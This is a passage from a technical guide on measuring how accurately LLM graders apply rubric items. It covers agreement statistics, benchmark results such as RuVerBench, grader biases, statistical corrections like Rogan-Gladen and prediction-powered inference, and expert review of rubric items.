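| Always "met" | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

The useless grader reaches 80% raw agreement because 80% of the items are met. The other three measures show that it is useless. They also distinguish the first two graders, which have the same raw agreement but make different mistakes.

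Kappa and macro-F1 depend on how common each verdict is, so they are hard to compare across rubric sets. If the first grader still judged 95% of met items and 60% of unmet items correctly on a harder set with 40 met items and 60 unmet ones, its kappa would fall to 0.50 and its macro-F1 to 0.74, but its balanced accuracy would stay at 0.775.

The table is needed alongside any single summary number because it shows the direction of the errors. Penalty items need a separate table, because wrongly marking one as met takes points away. Accuracy is also harder to estimate for the rarer verdict. The grader was right on 60% of unmet items, but there were only 20 of them, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. An evaluator who worries about false credit should therefore plan the sample around how many unmet items it will contain.

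### RuVerBench: 2,458 human verdicts

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* tests graders on long material, using a test set called RuVerBench. The set has 1,615 verdicts on research reports, which average about 7,100 tokens, and 843 on transcripts of coding agents, which average 49,400. The researchers first removed about 6% of the source items as ambiguous or impossible to verify, so the test is somewhat easier than ordinary grading. They tested several professional annotation teams and kept the most accurate one for each field. A second group, from within the project, labelled everything independently. The two sets of labels agreed on 90.4% of items (kappa 0.808), and the researchers rechecked every disagreement. The work took about 500 hours.

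Of the coding items, 698 are met and 145 are unmet, so a grader that always marked "met" would be right 82.8% of the time. To avoid rewarding this, the researchers calculated balanced accuracy within each of four categories of item and averaged the results. These are some of the scores, multiplied by 100:

| Grader | Research reports | Coding transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| People (average of the two groups) | 94.5 | 90.5 |
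| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |

The best models come close to the human graders, but the comparison slightly favours the humans because any verdict that both human groups gave was treated as correct, even if both were wrong. The human average for coding also combines two very different scores, 94.8 for the professionals and 86.2 for the internal group, and GPT-5.4 falls between them.

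A small model that looks adequate on one kind of material can fail on another. Qwen3.5-9B scored 6.6 points below the best model on research reports and 17.8 points below on transcripts. Results also vary with the kind of item. On research reports, GPT-5.4 scored 95.1 on items about format and 86.4 on reasoning. On transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8 on items about planning and 72.1 on tool use.

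When most items are met, a grader that scores 89.4 can still be wrong about many of the items it marks as unmet. If GPT-5.4 were equally accurate on met and unmet coding items, it would mark about 204 items as unmet, and about 74 of those (36%) would actually be met. A developer using these verdicts to find faults would investigate many that don't exist.

### The mistakes behind the scores

The researchers read the wrong verdicts and found two main patterns. In one, the grader accepts partial evidence. For example, one item required a table row to give a study's title, a statistical test and a finding about industry diversification, and Qwen3.5-27B marked the item as met because the row gave the market, the period and the main conclusion. In another case, an item required Chinese output, and DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an English reply because the user had written in English.

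A grader can also do the opposite and add a requirement. One research report described settings on the GitHub website that filter out suggestions matching public code. Claude Opus 4.7 marked the rubric item as unmet because the report hadn't called the settings a necessary safeguard.

How strict each model was depended on what it was grading. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding transcripts, where it often enforced conditions that were optional or didn't apply, but lenient on research reports, where it accepted near-matches. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be lenient on the transcripts and strict on the reports. An evaluator therefore has to check a grader on the material it will score, rather than choose one by its reputation for strictness.

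The leading models also made different mistakes. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on transcripts. Rao and Callison-Burch's study of decision models found shared mistakes, but that analysis covered only one grader's most confident errors, on rating scales. A majority vote among three strong graders with different weaknesses might correct some of their errors. The voting experiment on RuVerBench didn't test this, because it combined repeated verdicts from a single model.

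### Wording, batching and votes on RuVerBench

For that experiment and two others, the researchers used six models and a fixed fifth of the items. They changed the wording by adding a sentence to the instructions. The "flexible" version told the grader to accept equivalent wording, and the "strict" version told it to require explicit and complete evidence. The table shows how many points each change added or removed on coding transcripts, along with the effect of taking the majority of five verdicts instead of a single one:

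| Grader | Flexible wording | Strict wording | Five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −2.5 | −9.2 | +3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −8.1 | −1.0 | +4.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | −4.1 | −4.6 | +1.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +1.8 | +2.8 | +0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −5.6 | +8.5 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −5.2 | +11.8 | +2.0 |

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* concludes that weaker models are more sensitive to wording. The two weakest did gain the most from the strict wording, but Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six on transcripts, lost 9.2 points. On research reports, no change of wording shifted any model's score by more than 4 points.

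These figures are uncertain because they probably depend on few unmet items. The sample is a fifth of the coding items, or about 169. If it has the same mix as the full set, about 29 of those are unmet, an average of about seven in each of the four categories. Changing the verdict on one unmet item would then move the overall score by nearly two points.

Batching lowered accuracy more. With four or five items in one call, every model lost accuracy on transcripts, and with five, GLM-5.1 lost 35.4 points. Kimi K2.6 lost 20 points with only two items per call. On research reports, the changes ranged from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3. Grading many items in one call may therefore be safe for a memo or a report of moderate length, but a long transcript probably needs one call per item. The evidence for one requirement may be scattered through dozens of steps, and a grader checking several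 requirements at once appears to miss more of it.

Most of the benefit of repeated voting came from the first three to five votes. On reports, five votes never added more than 1.1 points. Voting helped more on transcripts, but GPT-OSS-120B got worse with more votes and lost 3.6 points with nine. Majority voting lowers accuracy on items that a grader gets wrong more often than right. If a grader has probability p of being right about an item each time, the majority of three votes is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is 0.896 for p = 0.8 but only 0.352 for p = 0.4. GPT-OSS-120B was wrong more often than right on 19.8% of the coding items, and adding votes made its errors on those items more likely.

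### The checks behind three benchmarks

Developers of large rubric sets usually publish some check of their grader, but the checks differ in what they measure.

HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 as its grader. Later papers quote a macro-F1 of 0.709 for the grader's agreement with physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the check on 3,000 examples and got 0.707. Physicians agreed with one another slightly less, at 0.681. The physicians' verdicts cover 34 recurring criteria, so the check provides little evidence of how well GPT-4.1 grades the many thousands of items that physicians wrote for single conversations.

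Newer models don't clearly do better on these labels. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) used a panel of Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The panel's majority verdict reached a macro-F1 of 0.681 against the physicians' majority, which happens to match the figure for the physicians among themselves. The comparison with GPT-4.1 is rough, because the samples differed and Han and Kim ran the models with little or no reasoning before the verdict. Physicians also disagree so much that a better model may have little room to improve its score.

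For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues built a test of graders called JudgeEval. They took partial reproductions of five papers, graded every final requirement by hand, and compared their grades with those of five model graders. The average F1 across papers was 0.49 for guessing, 0.73 for GPT-4o, 0.83 for o3-mini and 0.84 for o1. They chose o3-mini because it cost $66 per paper, while o1 cost $830. All five graders are now old, and five papers are a narrow sample of research code. Starace and colleagues say their grader is less accurate than an expert and call for tests with submissions designed to fool it.

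For ResearchRubrics, nine annotators supplied verdicts on 303 reports. Sharma and colleagues let people and models choose among "satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied", then repeated the analysis with "partially" counted as "not". Across three graders and three research systems, macro-F1 was between 0.53 and 0.57 with three levels and between 0.72 and 0.76 with two. They conclude that partial credit introduces ambiguity. Some of the rise of about 20 points, however, comes from the measure itself, as an invented set of 100 verdicts shows:

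| | Person: satisfied | Person: partially | Person: not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: satisfied | 44 | 6 | 2 |
| Grader: partially | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Grader: not | 1 | 8 | 21 |

With three levels, the F1 scores are 0.86, 0.32 and 0.70, for an average of 0.63. If "partially" counts as "not", 15 disagreements between those two levels disappear and the average rises to 0.86, although no verdict has changed. Random verdicts also score higher with fewer levels, about 0.50 with two and 0.33 with three when every level is equally common.

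The middle level may well be harder to apply, but comparing F1 averages can't show how much harder. A fairer test would be to check whether scores with partial credit match people's overall ranking of the reports more closely than scores without it.

### Agreement with itself, with other graders and with people

Papers sometimes call a grader "reliable" because it gives the same verdicts twice, or because a second model agrees with it. Neither result shows that it is right. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark for coding agents, measured all three kinds of agreement:

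| Comparison | Verdicts | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with itself, over five runs | 510 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with each other | 1,306 | 0.74 to 0.84 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 with people | 200 | 0.78 to 0.88 |

When Opus 4.5 graded the same 30 responses five times, all five verdicts agreed on 99.2% of items, so random variation in the grader will hardly affect a repeated evaluation. High consistency doesn't mean the verdicts are correct, since a grader that marks every item as met would also be perfectly consistent. On RuVerBench's coding transcripts, GPT-OSS-120B's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of only 0.68 points, but its balanced accuracy was 77.1.

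The rate at which two graders disagree sets a lower limit on their errors. The two graders that Rao and Callison-Burch used on ResearcherBench matched on 78.5% of items. About 54% would have matched by chance, which makes kappa 0.53. When two graders disagree on a yes-or-no item with a definite answer, exactly one of them is wrong. Their error rates must therefore add up to at least 21.5%, an average of at least 10.75%. Agreement doesn't set an upper limit on the errors, because both graders can be wrong on the same item.

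Disagreement between graders also helps identify which kinds of rubric items need checking. The two graders disagreed on 27.9% of the items about critical analysis, compared with 14% to 15% of those about listing things or going into depth.

Only the comparison with people measures accuracy, and in *SWE Atlas* it is the smallest of the three. Raghavendra and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 as their grader because its kappa with people was 0.88, compared with 0.84 for GPT-5. If met and unmet items were about equally common, that is a difference of four verdicts out of 200. The responses in the check came from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, so Opus 4.5 was grading some of its own responses.

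### More consensus without more accuracy

If several graders disagree about an item, its wording may be unclear. One possible fix is to rewrite the item until they agree, which requires no human labels. Han and Kim tested this approach in an experiment whose hypotheses and analysis they fixed in advance.

In one study, researchers split each rubric into small clauses and had five graders apply them to a development sample. A language model then rewrote the clauses on which the graders disagreed most. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other clauses in the same way. The graders scored new material with each version.

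The clearest result came from 400 news summaries that experts had rated from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Han and Kim measured agreement among graders with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle more than two graders. Rewriting the disputed clauses raised alpha from 0.577 to 0.646, while rewriting the other clauses had almost no effect, so disagreement did identify the clauses that graders were reading differently. But the panel's agreement with the experts did not improve. Its rank correlation with their ratings changed by −0.007, with a confidence interval from −0.037 to 0.021.

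Item C of the van rubric shows how this could happen. Suppose half the graders accept a warning about "charges for extra miles" and half require the figure of 12,000 miles. A model with no information about which reading the firm's owner prefers rewrites C to require the figure, and the graders now agree. But the owner would have been happy with the warning alone, so the agreed verdict is wrong more often than before.

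The experiment is less informative about yes-or-no items. On HealthBench, the only set made up entirely of them, neither consensus nor agreement with physicians changed significantly. The method rewrote only 5 of its 34 criteria, affecting about 15% of the verdicts. Han and Kim also warn that failing to detect a change doesn't prove there was none. They advise using disagreement between models to find unclear items, and a small set of human labels or the original guidelines to decide what those items should mean.

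### Errors that favour certain responses

Random grading errors make it harder to tell which system is better, but systematic errors can change which one scores higher. Comparing the model grader's verdicts with human verdicts can reveal such a bias if the evaluator breaks the errors down by direction (wrong yes or wrong no), system and type of response.

Leniency is often the easiest bias to see. *BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) used the Brazilian model Sabiá-4 to grade written answers to university entrance questions. Two people marked 200 items and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.82, while Sabiá-4 agreed with them at only 0.69 and 0.64. Most of its errors were giving credit that wasn't due. Rao and Callison-Burch's test with invented chatbot conversations mostly used rating scales, and Gemini 3 Flash's scores in it averaged 0.17 too high on a scale from 0 to 1.

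Santos and colleagues regard leniency as the safer direction for a benchmark that ranks models. That holds only if the grader is equally lenient to every system. Even then, weaker systems gain more, because false credit can only go to items a response has failed. If a grader wrongly passes 40% of unmet items and makes no other errors, a system that meets 90% of its items appears to meet 94%, and one that meets 50% appears to meet 70%. The ranking stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 40 points to 24.

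Graders may also favour models from their own family. A higher score doesn't prove favouritism, because the family's work may be better. To test for it, the evaluator needs human verdicts on responses from several companies' models, and can then compare how often the grader wrongly gives credit to its own family and to the others. Sabiá-4 wrote the *BLUEX v2* items, graded the answers and was one of the 21 models ranked. Santos and colleagues saw no sign of favouritism, but they checked only five models' answers to 11 questions, too few to rule out a modest bias.

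A panel of three graders from one company may provide less evidence than three independent graders would. The three Claude models in Han and Kim's panel agreed with each other more than three small models from different companies did, on all three datasets. The Claude models were also larger on average, so their shared family may not be the reason.

Longer responses tend to score higher. In ResearchRubrics, Sharma and colleagues found correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28 between length and rubric score for the Gemini and OpenAI systems, and a weaker correlation for Perplexity's. This could be fair, since a longer report has room to satisfy more items. It could also mean that graders find something resembling the required content in any long text. To test for this error, an evaluator can pad some reports with material that adds nothing relevant and check whether any items that require particular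 content change from unmet to met.

An item's wording can reverse a grader's verdict. In a preliminary test, Han and Kim used a HealthBench criterion that a response meets only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. They gave the graders an invented response that consisted entirely of a question. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the response asked for more information and should fail, then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna, on its lowest reasoning setting, also marked it as met. The grader's instructions matter too. The panel's macro-F1 was 0.619 with HealthBench's official instructions and 0.681 when Han and Kim asked only for a verdict. They hadn't planned this comparison in advance, but it suggests that a benchmark's standard instructions may not suit every grader.

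Order effects are best known from tasks where a grader picks one of two responses or a point on a scale. Rao and Callison-Burch counter them by randomizing the order of the options by default. Yes-or-no items leave less room for this bias, but when one call grades a whole rubric, the order of the items could still affect the verdicts. An evaluator can check this by grading a sample twice, with the items in a different order each time, and counting the verdicts that change.

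### What counts as right when experts disagree

The discussion so far assumes that the human verdicts are correct. That is reasonable for items anyone can check, such as whether a memo gives the lease cost as $24,000. If two people disagree about that, one of them has misread the memo. But on other items, two careful experts can read the same response and reach different conclusions because they disagree about medicine or about how much evidence the item requires.

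Such disagreement limits the score any grader can achieve. Suppose each physician gives the majority view of the profession on 80% of items and departs from it independently on the rest. Two physicians then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items. Even a grader that always gave the majority view would match an individual physician only 80% of the time, and the other 20% would count as the grader's errors.

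GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians slightly more than they agree with each other, possibly because its verdicts are closer to the common view than a typical physician's. That is useful in a grader, but the common view can still be wrong, and this agreement doesn't show that the model would notice what a specialist would notice in an unusual case.

Evaluators can choose the reference answers in several ways, and the choice affects what the grader's accuracy score measures. RuVerBench removed ambiguous items and rechecked those on which the two groups of people disagreed, so its scores mainly describe performance on items that have a clear answer. Han and Kim used the physicians' majority on HealthBench and excluded ties, which removed about 140 of 799 verdicts. Their published score therefore doesn't cover the cases on which the physicians were most divided. Evaluators can also ask the person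 who wrote an item what it was meant to require. This suits a company with its own standards, but the grader's accuracy then means agreement with one person.

An evaluator can also record the share of experts who marked each item as met. If three of five physicians did, the item's reference value is 0.6, and the evaluator can check whether a grader that returns probabilities is less certain on such items than on those where all five agree. If it is equally confident on both, its confidence doesn't reflect the experts' disagreement. If experts still disagree on many items after discussing them, a better grader won't help, and the rubric's writer needs to reword those items or give them less weight.

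## How item errors change the total score

Grading errors that mostly go one way push the total score up or down, however many tasks a benchmark has. Errors in random directions make the score vary, but less so as the evaluator adds tasks. An evaluator who has compared the grader's judgments with people's can estimate both effects.

### From item errors to the pass rate

Let p be the true share of items that the responses meet. Let s be the share of met items that the grader marks as met, and c the share of unmet items that it marks as unmet. The grader rightly passes s of the met items and wrongly passes 1 − c of the unmet ones, so:

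observed pass rate = sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)

Suppose a grader correctly marks 95% of met items (s = 0.95) and 85% of unmet items (c = 0.85). A system that truly meets 60% of its items then appears to meet 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 63%, and one that meets 50% appears to meet 55%. Both rates are too high, and the gap between the systems shrinks from 10 points to 8.

The gap is always multiplied by s + c − 1, here 0.80, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

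Grading errors can also make a score too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below (1 − c)/(2 − s − c) and too low when the true rate is above it. With these values of s and c, the threshold is 0.75, and a system that meets 90% of its items appears to meet 87%.

The formula also works for weighted scores if all the weights are positive and the grader is equally accurate on every item. But accuracy tends to vary between items. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a checklist grader that accepted 10.4% of absent elements and rejected 0.1% of present ones. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. If such lines carry large weights, the score is less accurate than the average error rate suggests.

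### How unequal accuracy reverses a ranking

If the grader is equally accurate on two systems and J is above zero, the better system still has the higher expected score. When accuracy differs, the order can reverse. Suppose system X meets 60% of its items, and the grader judges its plain reports with s and c both at 0.95. X appears to meet 59%. System Y meets only 50%, but its long reports contain many near-matches, which lower c to 0.70 while s stays at 0.95. Y appears to meet 62.5%, so it scores higher than X.

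*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example using biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large's grades put it 12.7 points behind. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. A second grader also got the order wrong, by a similar margin. These graders judged whole answers instead of rubric items, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

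### Random errors in one memo's score

Suppose the grader has a 10% chance of being wrong on each item of the van rubric, independently of the other items. Each verdict then has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. To get the standard deviation of the score, multiply this by the sum of the squared weights, take the square root and divide by the 20 positive points:

√(0.09 × (8² + 3² + 3² + 4² + 2² + 5²)) / 20 = √(0.09 × 127) / 20 ≈ 0.17

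A standard deviation of 0.17 is large for a task score that normally lies between 0 and 1. For the average score over 200 such tasks, the standard deviation falls to 0.17/√200, or about 0.012.

Heavy items contribute a disproportionate share of the variance because the formula squares the weights. Item A, the recommendation, has 32% of the absolute weight but causes half the variance (64/127). If a second check cut the error rate on A from 10% to 2%, the standard deviation would fall to 0.13. The same improvement on D, the page limit, would leave it at about 0.17.

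More items also reduce random error in the total score. With 100 equally weighted items and no penalties, the standard deviation for one response would be 0.03 if the item errors were independent. Similarly, Shen and colleagues argue that when rubrics are used to pick the better response, adding informative items can keep reducing mistakes if the items are uncorrelated, but overlapping items help less.

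Evaluators can measure part of the random error by grading the same responses again. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), two gradings of the same medical or science item agreed about 95% of the time. If two runs disagree on 5% of verdicts, the average variance of a verdict is half of that, 0.025. If every item had that variance, the van memo's score would have a standard deviation of about 0.09 between runs. That figure doesn't include mistakes that the grader repeats every time.

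### Errors that more tasks don't remove

A 10% error rate also creates a bias. A memo that meets every positive item and invents nothing should score 1.00, but its expected score is (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 5)/20 = 0.875. Adding tasks makes the average more precise but does not remove the bias, so two thousand perfect memos would still average about 0.875.

Errors on different tasks usually aren't independent either. A grader that accepts any mention of mileage as a warning will make the same mistake on many memos. If the score errors on any two of m tasks have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent errors. With 200 tasks and a correlation of only 0.05, the standard deviation rises from 0.012 to 0.040, and adding more tasks could not bring it below 0.038.

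The same formula applies to panels of graders. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had ten models pick the better of two responses and found an average correlation of 0.206 between their errors. The variance of the panel's average vote was therefore about 1 + 9 × 0.206 = 2.85 times as large as it would be with independent errors, which made the ten models only as precise as about 3.5 independent ones. Differences in model family or prompt style did not explain the shared errors.

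*CyclicJudge* (2026) measured how often a single grader's top-ranked model differed from a whole panel's as the grader scored more and more responses. The rate stayed between 0.49 and 0.51 on one benchmark and near 0.20 on another, MindEval. Extra responses averaged away the random noise but not the grader's own biases.

### When totals are steadier than items

Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a total. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, measured this with human graders. Two to five trained raters marked each of 631 German students' responses to eight tasks in economics and medicine. Most items were yes-or-no, and the total was an unweighted average of the item scores. The table compares agreement on the total with agreement on the items that went into it, measured by Krippendorff's alpha:

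| Task | Agreement on the total | Items with lower agreement than the total |
|---|---|---|
| Nudging (economics) | 0.653 | 6 of 6 |
| Pilot strike (economics) | 0.674 | 5 of 5 |
| Startup (economics) | 0.579 | 5 of 6 |
| Wind park (economics) | 0.707 | 6 of 6 |
| Breathing (medicine) | 0.717 | 8 of 15 |
| Eye (medicine) | 0.568 | 10 of 11 |
| Circulation (medicine) | 0.713 | 10 of 19 |
| Middle ear (medicine) | 0.754 | 13 of 19 |

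On the nudging task, agreement on whether the student reached a clear conclusion was almost at chance level (0.035), but agreement on the total score was 0.653. In medicine, the raters agreed more on many single items than on the total. Several of these items were about whether the student had named a particular treatment or complication.

So a total is often, but not always, steadier than its items. Even the best figure here, 0.754, is below the 0.80 that Baumartz and colleagues call good agreement. If the disputed conclusion item had carried half the total weight, the nudging total would probably have been much less steady.

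### Correcting the score with human labels

Suppose a company collects 10,200 memos on different lease-or-buy decisions and wants to know how many meet item C. The grader marks all of them, and people mark a random 200:

| | People: met | People: unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: met | 114 | 12 | 126 |
| Grader: unmet | 6 | 68 | 74 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

From this sample, s is 114/120 = 0.95 and c is 68/80 = 0.85. The grader marks the item as met in 66% of the other 10,000 memos.

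The Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, solves the pass-rate formula for p:

p = (observed rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1) = (0.66 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.80 ≈ 0.64

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method from 2023, instead subtracts the grader's average error in the labelled sample. The grader passed 63% of the 200 memos in that sample and people passed 60%, so the estimate is 0.66 − 0.03 = 0.63.

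A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human result and adds only a fraction of the difference between the grader's two pass rates. The fraction is set to make the estimate as precise as possible. Here it is about 0.81, which gives 0.60 + 0.81 × (0.66 − 0.63) ≈ 0.62. With a worse grader, the estimate depends more on the human labels.

| Method | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
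| Grader's raw rate | 0.66 | 0.65 to 0.67 |
| Human labels only | 0.60 | 0.53 to 0.67 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.64 | 0.59 to 0.69 |
| PPI | 0.63 | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| PPI++ | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.66 |

The raw rate has the narrowest interval only because that interval doesn't account for grading errors. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader with s = 0.9 and c = 0.7. For most true rates, the usual 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true rate. Their corrected interval, based on 200 labels, contained it about 95% of the time.

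PPI can also correct a whole rubric score without separate error rates for each item. If people give 50 randomly chosen memos an average of 0.62 and the grader gives the same memos an average of 0.69, the evaluator subtracts 0.07 from the grader's average on the remaining memos.

All these corrections treat the human labels as correct. The Rogan-Gladen formula also needs a grader that does better than chance, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states. The labelled sample should be random. Most work on PPI assumes that evaluators choose what to label without regard to earlier results, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains. An evaluator who sends only doubtful verdicts to people therefore can't put those labels directly into the formula.

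*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen when the sample is random and large. But the savings in human work can be modest. On one set of tasks in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024), intervals from earlier PPI methods were 93% as wide as those from human labels alone, and intervals from a new method were 85% as wide. Matching the new method with human labels alone would have taken about 38% more labels.

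With a poor grader, the Rogan-Gladen correction can be less precise than using the human labels alone. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a grader that is equally accurate on met and unmet items must be right more than about 85% of the time before the correction helps, even with unlimited model verdicts. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of responses, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

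### When the labelled sample is different

Suppose 50% of a new system's memos meet item C. With s = 0.95 and c = 0.85, the grader marks 55% of them as meeting it. The company has human labels only for a stronger system, which meets C 90% of the time. With the same s and c, the grader marks 87% of that system's memos as meeting C, which is 3 points too low. PPI therefore adds 3 points to the new system's score and gets 58%, further from the truth than the raw 55%. Rogan-Gladen gives the correct result, (0.55 − 0.15)/0.80 = 50%, because its correction depends only on s and c.

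Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason, but it fails when s or c changes. In the earlier example, applying the error rates for X's reports to both systems gives the correct 60% for X but 64% for Y, which actually meets 50%. The correction increases Y's false lead from 3.5 points to 3.9 because it divides the gap between the uncorrected scores by J.

In Fiedler's biology test, J was so low that the damage was much greater. With one set of labels for both models, Rogan-Gladen put Gemma 33.0 points behind, when it was 4.8 points ahead. With separate labels, the estimate was close to zero, but its interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. PPI++ with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 missed the true difference.

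Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each system and checking whether the values differ. A small difference doesn't prove that the systems can share labels. On the mathematics questions, the models were almost equally accurate and the interval for the difference in J included zero, but sharing labels still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Evaluators should therefore label responses from every system they compare, and a company monitoring one system should label new samples after that system changes.

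### Intervals that count tasks

ResearcherBench has 931 items but only 65 questions. Items for the same question are not independent, because a poor report fails many of them together. A confidence interval for the score should therefore use the question as the unit of sampling.

Rao and Callison-Burch used a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in a system's average score. A program draws 65 questions at random from the original 65, allowing repeats, and averages their scores. It repeats this many times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, OpenAI's system scored 0.620, with an interval from 0.569 to 0.670. Treating the 931 verdicts as independent and ignoring their weights would give roughly 0.59 to 0.65, which is much too narrow.

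To compare two systems, the evaluator should calculate the difference between their scores on each question and resample those differences. This removes much of the variation caused by some questions being harder than others. With Claude as the grader, Gemini's interval on ResearcherBench, from 0.640 to 0.741, overlaps with OpenAI's, but the difference between them was still significant in a paired test (p = 0.003).

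Resampling tasks shows how much the score might change with different tasks of the same kind. It does not reveal a grader's bias, because the same grader scored every task. An evaluator who corrects the score with human labels should also resample the labelled responses, which widens the confidence interval.

### What happened when the grader changed

On ResearcherBench, changing the grader changed which system ranked first. The original grader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, put OpenAI's system narrowly ahead of Gemini's, 0.703 to 0.693. Rao and Callison-Burch used two newer graders, and both put Gemini's system first. The original scores had no confidence intervals, so OpenAI's lead may have been due to chance.

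Other benchmarks show similar instability, mostly between systems with similar scores. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks from real workplaces, found that stronger graders generally gave lower scores. With capable graders, the strong systems stayed near the top and the weak ones near the bottom, but the order in the middle changed from grader to grader, especially for visual work.

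*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), which was not specific to rubrics, checked 15 pairs of models in which researchers expected one to beat the other. The main grader confirmed the expected result for 12 pairs, but only 8 held up under every grader that judged them.

In *QEDBENCH* (2026), seven model graders marked university-level proofs by five other models, and the choice of grader could greatly change how capable a model appeared. The patterns of scores were similar under two rubrics, one of which penalized methods too advanced for the course. This suggests that the scores depended more on the graders' own tendencies than on the rubric, so changing the rubric may not fix a disagreement between graders.

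### What a score report should state

Readers can judge a rubric score only if they know how the evaluator produced it. Fiedler's checklist for evaluations with model graders covers corrections, intervals and grader accuracy. Adapted to rubrics, and with details of the tasks and the grader added, a report should state:

- the grader's model, version and instructions, and the scoring rule
- the number of tasks, responses and items
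- whether the score is raw or corrected, and by which method
- how many verdicts people checked, how the evaluator chose them, and which systems they came from
- s, c and J for each system, with intervals
- the confidence interval for the score, and whether it covers the choice of tasks, repeated grading and the human labels
- for a comparison, the paired difference between the systems and its interval

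Results from a second grader are also worth including when two systems are close.

When J is low or differs clearly between systems, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the most favourable estimate. For the biology questions, an evaluator without the answer key should have declined to name a winner.

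## Testing whether the rubric measures what is wanted

Correcting for grading errors brings a rubric score closer to the one a perfect grader would give. Even that score can mislead if the rubric contains bad items, because a perfect grader would apply them as strictly as the good ones. A score is valid for a purpose if it supports the conclusions people draw from it. For example, a rubric that mostly counts pages could be a valid measure of effort but useless for choosing a financial adviser.

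Evaluators can ask experts whether each item is necessary, score responses whose quality they already know, check whether individual items separate good work from bad, and compare total scores with experts' overall judgements. Asking experts about the items requires no responses, so evaluators usually do it first.

### Expert review of each item

In 1975 the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple measure, the content validity ratio (CVR). The members of a panel say independently whether an item is essential. If n of the N members say yes, then:

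CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

The ratio is 1 if everyone calls the item essential, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if nobody does. Suppose ten people who advise small firms review the positive items of the van rubric:

| Item | "Essential" votes | CVR |
|---|---|---|
| A: recommends leasing | 10 | 1.0 |
| B1: correct lease cost | 8 | 0.6 |
| B2: correct purchase cost | 9 | 0.8 |
| C: mileage limit as a risk | 7 | 0.4 |
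| D: fits on one page | 3 | −0.4 |

D's negative ratio is not a reason to delete it. The firm asked for one page, and few panelists called the item essential, which fits its low weight. A negative ratio would be a problem for an item worth 8 points. Small panels also give weak evidence. If ten people voted by tossing coins, there would be a 17% chance that at least seven of them called an item essential.

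Reviewers for large benchmarks are asked whether they agree with each item, and they can agree that an item is correct and clear without thinking it essential. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 finance and law tasks with 19,356 items. A second expert reviewed and edited each task, and an independent expert then marked every item "agree" or "disagree". The experts agreed with 93.9% of the items. *PRBench* deals with necessity through the weights. Writers first choose one of six levels of importance for each item, and only items without which a response would fail the request get 8 to 10 points.

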